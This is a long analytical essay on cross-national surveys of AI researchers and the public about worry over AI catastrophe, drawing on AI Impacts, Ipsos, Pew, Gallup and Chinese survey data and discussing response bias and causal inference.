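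The difference between 5% and 10% may be smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when opinions barely change. Grace and colleagues used three versions of the direct question, and in each version between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The median was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. So the median doubled with a difference of at most ten percentage points in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. The regional gap in that share could be similar, or even smaller.

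### The same people, two kinds of question

A median estimate of 5% to 10% for catastrophe and only 3.4% of researchers naming existential risk as their main worry could both be true of the same people. Suppose every researcher thought that AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the internet with falsehoods. If they all worried most about the likelier harm, their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, but nobody would mention extinction when asked an open question about their main worry.

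The 2023 survey suggests that many researchers do think this way. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The UCL respondents also often mentioned misinformation, so the two samples may differ less than the headlines suggest.

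As in public polls, an open question records only a respondent's first one or two worries, however serious the others are. A probability question, by contrast, gets a number even from people who have never thought about the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise suggests that the survey may have leaned towards alarm.

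AI Impacts' *FAQ* concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but argues that they are still informative because they counter the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. In one experiment, college graduates who saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, before estimating the risk of extinction from AI gave estimates almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents overstated a tiny risk in this way, because someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

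That is a good reason to think most respondents did not mean a negligible risk, but it doesn't show that 5% was a considered estimate. The exact number matters less for comparing regions if people from different regions use round numbers the same way, which nobody appears to have checked.

Researchers' views about future AI also affect which worries come to mind. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were far more likely to worry about hype. If researchers from Asia expect human-level machines sooner, as they did in both AI Impacts surveys, they might also name extinction more often. The UCL team could check this by comparing answers by country.

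### A survey of scholars and others in China

The most direct evidence from China comes from an older survey, which the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence and a partner institute ran between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the results and defines "strong AI" as AI that equals or surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. Of the 1,032 participants, about 29% were AI scholars or developers, and 38% worked outside science and scholarship.

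Of the participants, 68% said strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, and 77% said people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both opinions. AI professionals were less likely than other participants to see an existential risk. But the survey also included 63 experts with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, and 44 of the 61 who answered the question (72%) saw such a risk.

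These figures are far above the 17% of students at two elite Chinese universities who agreed in 2024 that AI could threaten the human race. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Zeng and Sun told participants to imagine AI at least as intelligent as people, which many of the students doubted would ever exist. A person can also say that something "poses a risk" while thinking that disaster is very unlikely. The Chinese term for "existential risk" may have been ambiguous too. Still, when Zeng and Sun's participants described the risks in their own words, the most common theme was that strong AI would be uncontrollable, and some wrote that it might destroy humanity.

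The Chinese answers are compatible with those of researchers elsewhere. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Someone who gives that estimate could easily also say that strong AI poses an existential risk, as 68% of the Chinese respondents did, so the two figures may reflect much the same opinion.

The two sources seem to conflict on timing. Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese participants expect strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad, but the AI Impacts respondents from China expected human-level machines much sooner than the Americans did. Zeng and Sun's comparison is weak, however, because the 89% they cite includes everyone who chose "after 2120", which has no upper limit. The most popular date in their survey was 2050, 29 years from 2021, which is close to the 28 years that researchers from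 China gave AI Impacts in 2016.

The sample may overstate concern among Chinese experts. Zeng and Sun's team posted the survey publicly and shared it through contacts on WeChat, so nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond. Zeng has warned of extinction from AI in a briefing to the UN Security Council, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American organisation that works on extinction risk from AI. His contacts may share his concerns. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao warning about "existential risks". These statements show that the arguments have reached leading Chinese researchers, but not how many accept them.

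### Are the gaps smaller than among the public?

The available surveys show no sign that researchers from Asia worry less about catastrophe than researchers from the West. In the 2026 AI Monitor, a survey of the public, Americans were 24 points more likely than Chinese people to say that AI makes them nervous. But being nervous about AI is different from worrying about catastrophe. Pollsters have rarely asked the public in Asia about extinction, so the Asian and Western publics might not differ much on that either.

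Researchers do resemble the public on the question about good and bad outcomes, which is the closest match to a general sentiment question. Those who had studied in Asia gave more weight to good outcomes and less to moderately bad ones. The regional difference in hope seems to persist among people who have spent years researching AI, but there is no matching difference in fear of catastrophe. This counts against the simple cultural explanation that people who grow up in Asia learn to see AI as harmless.

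Differences within the profession give some support to the exposure explanation. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found, in a survey of AI experts, that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Hearing the arguments may make researchers worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to seek out those arguments.

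Researchers' liking for their own subject probably also narrows the gaps between countries. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that a Pew survey found American AI experts significantly more optimistic than the American public. Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States, so its results cannot show whether Asian experts are also more optimistic than their public. If the difference between experts and the public is smaller in Asia because the public there is already enthusiastic, Western and Asian researchers would be more alike than their publics, regardless of which arguments they had heard.

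The remaining problem is that most researchers do not answer surveys.

| Fieldwork | Source | Responses | Response rate | How the survey identifies place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | Undergraduate university |
| 2021 | Zeng and Sun | 1,032 | Unknown | Survey of people in China |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | Undergraduate university |
| 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 | 4% (7.6% started) | Country of work |

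A low response rate does no harm if the people who answer have the same opinions as those who don't. It distorts a comparison between regions when worried people are keener to answer in one region than in another. The share of worried people among those who respond is

observed share = *p* × *a* ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

where *p* is the true share who are worried, *a* is the response rate among them and *b* is the response rate among everyone else. Suppose that 40% of researchers in two regions are worried. In the first, 15% of both groups respond, so the survey correctly finds 40%. In the second, 18% of the worried and 13% of the others respond. The overall rate is again 15%, but the survey finds 48%. When only about 4% respond, even smaller differences matter. Rates of 5% and 3.3% would turn a true 40% into 50%.

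The kinds of researchers who answer these surveys may differ between countries. AI Impacts offered each participant $50, after a trial in which people offered money responded much more often, but participants in some countries could only direct the money to charity. The UCL team paid nothing and wrote only in English, which may have put off researchers who read papers in English but dislike writing it. All of these surveys except Zeng and Sun's also miss people who publish only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean, who may know the English-language debate least well.

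AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents and found that researchers who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part. Those who did take part gave higher estimates of the risk, so AI Impacts argues that a perfectly representative survey would have found slightly more concern overall. This argument accounts for the lower response rate in that group, but not for the possibility that its most worried members were the ones who responded.

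Selective response could hide a modest regional gap, but probably not a large one. A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents from Asia put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If the true share were only 25%, worried researchers would have to have been three times as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of about 25% and 8%. So large a difference seems unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left at the questions about extinction.

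## Did worry outside the English-speaking world rise after the 2023 warnings?

Two public warnings in spring 2023 put AI catastrophe in the news around the world. If English-language debate makes people afraid, worry should have risen afterwards, especially in English-speaking countries. Surveys that repeat a question are a good way to test this, because the effects of translation and answering habits largely cancel out when researchers compare a country with its own past.

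### The two statements and their signatories

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of its questions was whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

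Some Chinese scientists signed too. Zeng Yi signed both statements, and Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University signed the one in May. Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu. Few well-known figures from Japan or South Korea signed either statement.

News agencies carried both statements worldwide, and in China Zeng's research centre soon polled people about the proposed pause. It is harder to tell how much attention non-English media gave to extinction, because they were also covering other AI news. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Japan's prime minister and talked of opening an office there. People in those countries heard a lot about AI that spring, but they may not have heard that it might cause human extinction.

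### Nervousness before and after

The Ipsos AI Monitor has one wave from before the warnings and one from just after them. According to Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*, interviews for the first wave ran from 19 November to 3 December 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ipsos calls this the 2022 wave because it published the results in January 2022. Interviews for the 2023 wave ran from 26 May to 9 June. Everyone in that wave answered about two months after the March letter, but some answered before the May statement, which appeared on the fifth of the 15 days.

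The late 2021 figures below come from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the rest come from the yearly results in the latest AI Monitor.

| AI products make me nervous | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Britain | 50% | 65% | 61% | 64% | 62% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | 64% | 63% | 67% |
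| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 44% | 43% | 45% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 46% | 44% | 41% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| China | 30% | no data | no data | 34% | 40% |

Worry clearly rose outside the English-speaking world. Ipsos (2024) reported a 12-point increase in 18 months and found some increase in every country it could compare. Twenty countries outside the English-speaking group have figures for 2021, 2023 and 2026. On average, 37% of people in these countries were nervous in late 2021, 48% in mid-2023 and 46.5% in 2026.

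Some countries did not follow that average. In Japan, nervousness rose by only three points between the first two waves, which could be chance, and by another eight over the next three years. China's levels for 2023 and 2024 are unknown, but more than half of its ten-point rise came in the final year. So in Japan and perhaps China, two of the countries where worry is lowest, much of the increase came too late to be an immediate reaction to the 2023 warnings. In Türkiye, nervousness climbed from 48% to 58% by 2024 but was back at 48% in 2026, even though Ipsos describes it as higher in every market than five years ago.

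### Did English-speaking countries change more?

Everyone lived through the same 18 months, so a rise in nervousness does not by itself show what caused it. Difference-in-differences is a method for dealing with this. It takes the change in a group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it did not affect, or affected less:

estimated effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

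One way to estimate the warnings' effect is to compare a country where people could read them in their own language with one where they could not, using the second country's change as an estimate of what would have happened in the first without the warnings. Nervousness rose by 15 points in Britain and nine in Germany, which gives an estimated effect of six points. Replacing Germany with France, where nervousness rose by 20 points, gives an estimate of minus five, which would imply that reading the warnings in English made people calmer.

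Averaging several countries makes the estimate depend less on any one of them. The average for Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States rose 14.5 points, from 50.5% to 65%. The table compares this rise with the change in four sets of other countries.

| Comparison countries | Late 2021 | 2023 | Change | Extra rise in the four English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in continental Europe | 35.4% | 48.4% | 13.0 | 1.5 |
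| All 20 outside the English-speaking group | 36.8% | 47.8% | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Japan and South Korea | 26.0% | 33.5% | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Malaysia, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye | 49.0% | 53.3% | 4.3 | 10.2 |

The last row best fits the exposure explanation. About half the people in those four countries were already nervous in 2021, as in the English-speaking countries, but that share rose little afterwards. But the samples in three of the four were probably only about 500 people each, and South Africa has a large English-language press, so it is a poor example of a country the warnings didn't reach.

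The comparison with all 20 countries leaves less room for selective choice, but the extra rise of 3.5 points is within the margin of error of about four points. That margin is wide because changes varied so much between countries, from one point in South Africa to 24 in Italy. The extra rise also appears only when changes are measured in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, nervousness rose by 29% in the English-speaking countries and 30% in the others.

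The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had published the warnings. Researchers usually check this by looking at several earlier waves, but Ipsos has only one. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup carries out for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people in more than 100 countries in 2019 and 2021 whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm them. Both waves predate the warnings, so they could show whether opinion of AI was already worsening faster in English-speaking countries than elsewhere.

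Newspapers in the comparison countries also reported the warnings. If the warnings made French and British readers much more afraid, but by the same amount, the method would estimate an effect of zero. It can detect only the additional effect of being in an English-speaking country.

Whether or not these assumptions hold, about three-quarters of today's gap in nervousness between the four English-speaking countries and the other 20 existed before ChatGPT and both warnings. Nervousness was already about 14 points higher in the English-speaking countries in late 2021, and it was 18.5 points higher by 2026. The events of 2023 cannot have contributed to the earlier gap, but older English-language debate could have, since well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking had been warning about AI since 2014.

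### The problem of ChatGPT

Ipsos gives the credit for the jump to ChatGPT, whose introduction Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likens to an earthquake. The evidence for this is mainly timing, and the timing fits the warnings too. Both arrived between the first two waves, so the estimated effect is a sum:

estimate = extra effect of the warnings + extra effect of ChatGPT + extra effect of everything else

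ChatGPT's effect would cancel out of this calculation if it had made people equally nervous everywhere, but there is no reason to expect that, because people adopted it faster in some countries than in others and OpenAI did not offer it in mainland China. No calculation with these two waves can distinguish, for example, between two cases that would both give an estimate of 3.5. In the first, ChatGPT adds ten points of nervousness in every country, and the warnings add 4.5 in English-speaking countries and one elsewhere. In the second, the warnings have no effect, and ChatGPT adds 14.5 points in English-speaking countries and 11 elsewhere.

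In the same surveys, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose between late 2021 and 2023 in 18 of the 24 countries with figures for both years, by an average of three points across all 24. It rose from 38% to 46% in Britain, from 31% to 37% in France and from 42% to 52% in Japan. A warning about extinction gives people no reason to see more benefits in AI. A striking new product can increase both worry and perceived benefits, because it shows people what AI is good for and what it might do to their jobs. ChatGPT therefore probably accounts for more of the rise in worry than the warnings do, at least in countries where both increased.

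A small change in how Ipsos drew its samples could also have raised agreement with both statements, but it would explain only about three points of the 12-point rise in nervousness. People may also have understood "products and services using artificial intelligence" differently in 2023 than in 2021. In the first wave, Ipsos explained AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. Someone who thought of film recommendations in 2021 and of ChatGPT in 2023 could give a more nervous answer without having changed their mind about either.

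A local event could have distorted the comparison for Italy. It had the largest rise of any country, and its regulator had blocked ChatGPT shortly before the 2023 interviews. By 2024, Italian nervousness had fallen by six points. This is consistent with the dispute having alarmed people temporarily, although the fall is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

Ipsos could separate the effect of the May statement from that of ChatGPT using the interviews it already has. People who answered from 26 to 29 May 2023 did so six months after ChatGPT's release but before the statement, while those who answered later could have seen it. If interviews were spread evenly over the 15 days, a sample of 1,000 would include about 270 people from before the statement and 730 from after it, and a difference between the two groups would have to exceed about seven percentage points to be distinguishable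 from chance. Pooling countries by language would make much smaller differences detectable. Ipsos would have to account for possible differences between people who answer surveys promptly and those who take a week.

### A repeated question about losing control

Ipsos has also repeated a question about loss of control. Each autumn it asks people in about 30 countries what they expect to happen in the coming year, including whether a rogue AI program "that can't be shut down" will cause significant havoc. The results cover China, Japan and South Korea, where survey data on loss of control are rare.

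Ipsos' *Global Advisor Predictions 2024* (2023) found that 35% on average thought this likely, eight points more than a year earlier. Interviews ran from 20 October to 3 November 2023. If the 2022 survey ran at the same time of year, it took place just before ChatGPT's release. The table also gives answers about an asteroid hitting the Earth.

| Likely in the coming year | Rogue AI, 2022 | Rogue AI, 2023 | Change | Asteroid, 2023 | Rogue AI minus asteroid, 2023 |
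|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 48% | 12 | 36% | 12 |
| South Korea | 29% | 38% | 9 | 17% | 21 |
| France | 25% | 35% | 10 | 15% | 20 |
| United States | 25% | 35% | 10 | 18% | 17 |
| Canada | 17% | 33% | 16 | 17% | 16 |
| Germany | 32% | 31% | −1 | 13% | 18 |
| Britain | 21% | 31% | 10 | 15% | 16 |
| Australia | 29% | 31% | 2 | 20% | 11 |
| Japan | 18% | 23% | 5 | 10% | 13 |

In China, South Korea and France, expectations of rogue AI rose about as much as in the United States. Among the countries with figures for both years, the average rise was 9.5 points in the four English-speaking countries and 6.7 in the other 27. This difference of about three points is similar to the one for nervousness and could just as easily be due to chance, because the rise was 16 points in Canada but only two in Australia.

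On this question, the English-speaking countries were slightly below the average of the other countries in both years, and people in China were more likely to expect rogue AI than people in the United States.

The survey doesn't establish that Chinese people are especially afraid of AI, because more than a third of Chinese respondents also expected an asteroid to hit the Earth within a year, twice the American share. Some may have been thinking of small meteorites, but many were probably willing to call most things on the list likely. Subtracting each country's asteroid figure from its AI figure, a crude correction for this habit, puts China below the United States and South Korea above it. It also leaves the four English-speaking countries only two points above the other 27 on average. Japan is low with or without the correction.

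The average share of people who expected an asteroid impact did not change between 2022 and 2023, so people had not simply become more inclined to predict disasters. In China, however, that share rose by six points, which suggests that up to half of the 12-point rise in worry about AI there had nothing to do with AI.

The following autumn, Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) put the average at 35% again. Ipsos found this surprising because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world that July, but people seem to have regarded the crash as an ordinary software failure. Expectations of rogue AI, like nervousness, jumped in the year of ChatGPT and the warnings and then levelled off.

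This question is still a poor measure of worry about AI catastrophe. Havoc can be temporary, and the question covers only one year, so someone who expects AI to escape human control in 2040 should answer "unlikely".

### From 2023 to late 2026

American opinion followed a similar course. According to Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the following summer it was 52%. Concern therefore barely changed before the release or in the two weeks after it, then rose as people began using ChatGPT and the warnings appeared. A survey in February 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular but the March letter had not been written, would have shown much more clearly how much of the rise came before the warnings.

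American concern has since stayed between 50% and 52%, including in the June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026). But concern has kept rising among younger adults, whereas most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. The share of Americans who are mainly excited has fallen from 18% to 9% since 2021.

Elsewhere, Pew's international surveys cover only the most recent change. In 2026 Lippert reported growing concern in some of 37 countries. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 48% to 52% in a year in Brazil, and from roughly half (Pew Research Center, 2025) to 53% in Australia. These changes are small, and they occurred in both an English-speaking and a non-English-speaking country.

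In the AI Monitor, nervousness rose by six points in both China and Japan between spring 2025 and spring 2026. It fell by six points in Brazil, the opposite of Pew's result, and by two in Britain. Japan's figure had fallen by four points the year before, so part of its rise may be a return to normal. Among about 30 countries, one or two are likely to show a change this large by chance. If the rises in China and Japan are real, they are hard to attribute to English-language warnings, because nervousness hardly moved in most English-speaking countries over the same year.

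None of these international surveys can show the effect of the warnings of September 2026, because their interviews ended before then. In the same week as the warnings, YouGov found that people in Britain were increasingly worried about AI's impact, but in the AI Monitor, British nervousness was slightly lower in spring 2026 than in 2023. Either opinion changed during 2026 or YouGov's questions measure something other than nervousness about products.

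None of these series includes an extinction question asked both before and after the 2023 warnings, which would be stronger evidence than any of them. YouGov began asking Americans about the end of the human race only after the March letter. Their answers barely changed between April 2023 and spring 2026, so concern did not keep growing, but the letter may already have raised it. For countries outside the English-speaking world, the repeated rogue AI question is a partial substitute. During the year of the warnings, more people in France and South Korea, as well as the United States, came to expect a dangerous loss of control, but the question does not measure whether more of them came to expect extinction.

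The September 2026 poll for Politico can serve as a starting point for France, Germany and Spain, but its interviews took place just after a new round of warnings, so it doesn't measure how many people feared extinction before those warnings.

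## Which explanation fits best across many countries?

An explanation that fits Japan or Nigeria alone may fit by chance, so it should also hold across dozens of countries. Gallup's 2026 World Poll is well suited to checking this because it does not require respondents to be online.

### Gallup's worried West

Gallup found that among people who knew about AI, a median of 72% across 37 countries felt at least one positive emotion about it and 41% felt at least one negative emotion, according to the Russian news report *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026). Curiosity was the most common feeling, and worry was the most common negative one. Negative feelings were more common than positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries, most people who knew about AI expected it to improve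 their daily lives.

Worry was highest in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), Britain (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). These percentages leave out people who had never heard of AI. That matters little in Singapore, where 96% of adults had heard of it, but in Malawi only 12% had, so the results there cover only about one adult in eight.

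People in rich Western countries also use AI more. In seven of these countries, an average of 29% of people used it every day, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. But within a country, daily users tend to worry less than other people. Gallup calls this the "paradox of the worried West".

| Worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
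| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% | 64% |

Occasional users are more worried than people who have never tried AI, so worry does not fall steadily as use rises. Use also can't explain why Americans are so worried, since even American daily users are slightly more worried than the Dutch public as a whole. In Canada, daily users are about 17 points less worried than everyone else. The share of daily users is 12 points higher in the rich Western countries than in the rest. If daily use reduced worry by that much everywhere, the rich Western countries should be about two points less worried than the rest (0.12 × 17), but they are the most worried of all.

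Americans who use AI more often trust it more. Among daily users, 45% strongly trust its accuracy, compared with 26% of weekly users and 8% of people who have never used it. Gallup does not claim that using AI reduces worry. Its senior scientist told Gault that experience may make people comfortable with AI, or that people who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

Changes over time don't settle whether using AI affects worry either. Laughlin found that ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares of users in Japan each rose 15.5 points in a year, and trust rose too. Americans also found more reasons to use AI, but their opinion of it got worse. To test this, researchers could give a random half of a sample a free chatbot subscription and compare the two halves' worry a few months later.

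Gallup's scientist also suggested that general distress may affect the answers. This explanation fits Egypt and the Palestinian territories better than the Netherlands, which regularly ranks among the world's happiest countries. The World Poll asks people whether they felt worry or stress the day before, so Gallup could compare equally stressed people in different countries. If general distress is the cause, most of the gap in worry about AI should disappear in that comparison.

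He said worry about AI seemed to be "a uniquely Western phenomenon". It could equally be specific to people who read English. English is the main language in five of the seven countries Gallup found most worried. The other two are Malta, where it is an official language, and the Netherlands, where most people speak it well. Results for Germany and France would help to show which explanation is right.

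### Patterns that reverse within countries

Gallup's results are a paradox only if a pattern among countries must also hold among the people who live in them. Assuming that it must is called the ecological fallacy. An invented example with 100 people in each of two countries shows how the pattern can reverse:

| | Daily users | Of whom worried | Other people | Of whom worried | Total worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
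| Rich country | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 48 (80%) | 72 |
| Poorer country | 10 | 3 (30%) | 90 | 36 (40%) | 39 |

The rich country has more users and more worry, although users are less worried than non-users in both countries. If daily users in the poorer country rose to 40 and each group stayed as worried as before, the number of worried people there would fall from 39 to 36 (12 users and 24 others). Someone who looked only at the national totals might instead predict that worry there would climb towards 72% as more people took up AI.

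The reversal happens because something else makes both users and non-users more worried in the rich country. It could be the news they read, their culture or their distrust of the authorities. Researchers can look for that cause by comparing countries, but the comparison cannot show which people within a country are worried.

Income follows this pattern in real surveys. Richer countries are somewhat more worried than poorer ones, but richer people are less worried than poorer people in the same country. The Economics Observatory, a British economics website, points out that in every country in Pew's 2025 survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned (59% against 18% in Greece). This does not mean that countries with older populations worry more. Ipsos (2025) found that median age did not account for most of the differences between countries, and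 Japan, which has the oldest population in the survey, was the least nervous.

### Trust in government

In spring 2025, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, to test whether trust in government makes people less nervous about AI. The share who did ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Ipsos suggested that low trust could explain some of the nervousness in the United States, and noted that trust was also high in many of the countries where people were most excited about AI.

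Several countries fit the idea. Trust in the government was also low in Britain (39%) and Canada (40%), where people are very nervous. It was higher in Indonesia (76%) and Poland (61%), where 43% and 40% of people were nervous.

About as many countries don't fit this pattern. Japan had almost the same level of trust as the United States (32%) but was the least nervous of the 30 countries. South Koreans were less trusting than average (46%) but also calm. People in India, Chile and Singapore were more trusting than average but also more nervous. In India, 65% agreed with each statement.

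Across all 30 countries, the correlation between trust and nervousness is almost zero (0.04). Without the five English-speaking countries, it is about 0.4, so more trusting countries were, if anything, more nervous. Trust correlates much more strongly with excitement (0.71). The habit of agreeing with survey statements probably raises all three figures.

Evidence from within countries gives the trust explanation little support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who trusted their government were neither more nor less likely than others to want AI regulated, while people who thought AI risky were more likely to want it. Wanting regulation is different from being worried, but if trust in government strongly shaped how people see AI's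 dangers, there should have been some connection between trust and support for regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would make the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Participants chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. This method is less affected than agree-or-disagree questions by people's tendency to agree, because participants have to pick one proposal.

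A country's nervousness about AI is a poor guide to how much caution its people want. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was small enough to be due to chance. Germans resemble Americans on this measure, although far fewer Germans say that AI makes them nervous. Indians are among the most nervous in the Ipsos survey but give safety little priority.

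### Measuring culture directly

Comparing countries is a crude way to study culture, because countries also differ in income, government and news. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a theory about how people see themselves. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to other people and to their surroundings, which also influence them. Earlier research found that the independent view was more common among European Americans and the interdependent view among Chinese people, while African Americans combined the two.

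In a pilot study, Ge and colleagues confirmed that Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans or African Americans to want their environment to influence them. They then asked people from all three groups to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more open to AI with autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. African Americans resembled each of the other groups in some ways.

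The African American group makes this study more informative than a comparison of only China and the United States. Black and white Americans share a government and a national economy, and both can follow the English-language debate, so those factors cannot easily explain a difference between them. But Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they asked what people want rather than what they fear. Someone who sees little need to control AI may be less alarmed about losing control of it, or may not have considered that possibility.

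In a larger study, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Bonnefon, Rahwan and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job requires traits such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could have those traits. The further people thought AI fell short of a job's requirements, the more they feared its use in that job. Differences between countries in these two beliefs also helped predict differences in fear.

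Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Türkiye, Japan and China. Countries in both surveys rank similarly in each, except Türkiye, which is near the middle of the 2026 AI Monitor. The study also identifies a belief that could produce the fear, but it does not show where that belief comes from. In addition, a person can distrust an AI judge without expecting AI to escape human control.

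The leading concern about AI also differs between countries. Biały and colleagues report that it was losing jobs to automation in India and South Africa, and system failure in Japan. These concerns could reflect circumstances as much as culture, since Japan relies heavily on automated systems and many Indians have little protection if they lose their jobs.

Culture should also change slowly. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed. If that rise was real, culture cannot have caused it. But the 2026 AI Monitor gives no earlier figures for India, perhaps because Ipsos no longer considers them comparable.

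### How much depends on the country

Most disagreement about AI is within countries, even when the gaps between countries are large. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States were surveyed in January 2026. They rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the variation in their ratings was between countries (a variance of 0.079 out of a total of 1.65), much as in the survey about driverless cars and robot surgery. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from a country whose average is a typical distance above the international average would be more supportive than a random person from a country equally far below it about 62% of the time. If the two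 countries did not differ, it would be 50%.

When Jungherr and colleagues controlled for people's other attitudes and their age, sex and education, the variance between countries fell by 48%. The strongest predictor of support was believing that AI benefits society. So countries differ partly because some have more AI optimists, and not because optimism affects support differently in each country. This doesn't explain why China has more optimists than Germany.

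The study is also one of the few on AI to test measurement invariance, meaning whether the questions work the same way in every country. Across all six items, the link between people's answers and their underlying attitude was equally strong in every country, but people with the same attitude could give higher or lower answers depending on where they lived. Jungherr and colleagues could compare national averages fairly only after they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. Their 5% figure comes from all six items together, so some of it may reflect how people answer rather than what they think.

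Participants also rated statements about losing control over their lives to AI and about unchecked AI becoming an existential threat to humanity. Such statements are rare in surveys that include China, but Jungherr and colleagues combined the ratings with those for statements about jobs and voter manipulation, then used the result to predict support for military AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk were slightly more supportive. They may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it, or they may tend to give high ratings.

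In a similar calculation with the 2026 AI Monitor, differences between countries account for about 4% of the variation in whether people say AI makes them nervous, compared with about 11% for excitement. Knowing where someone lives therefore does little to predict whether they are nervous about AI, and somewhat more to predict whether they are excited about it.

### Different patterns for nervousness and excitement

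The two feelings also follow different patterns across countries. The table shows how much of the variation between national averages each factor accounts for by itself. It uses the 2026 AI Monitor for 32 countries, except for trust in government, which comes from the 30 countries in the 2025 survey. The income groups are the World Bank's for 2025, and "Asian" covers the eight countries from India to Japan.

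| Factor | Nervousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking or not | 47% | 24% |
| High income or middle income | 1% | 57% |
| Asian or not | 1% | 49% |
| Expecting AI to improve the economy | 2% | 72% |
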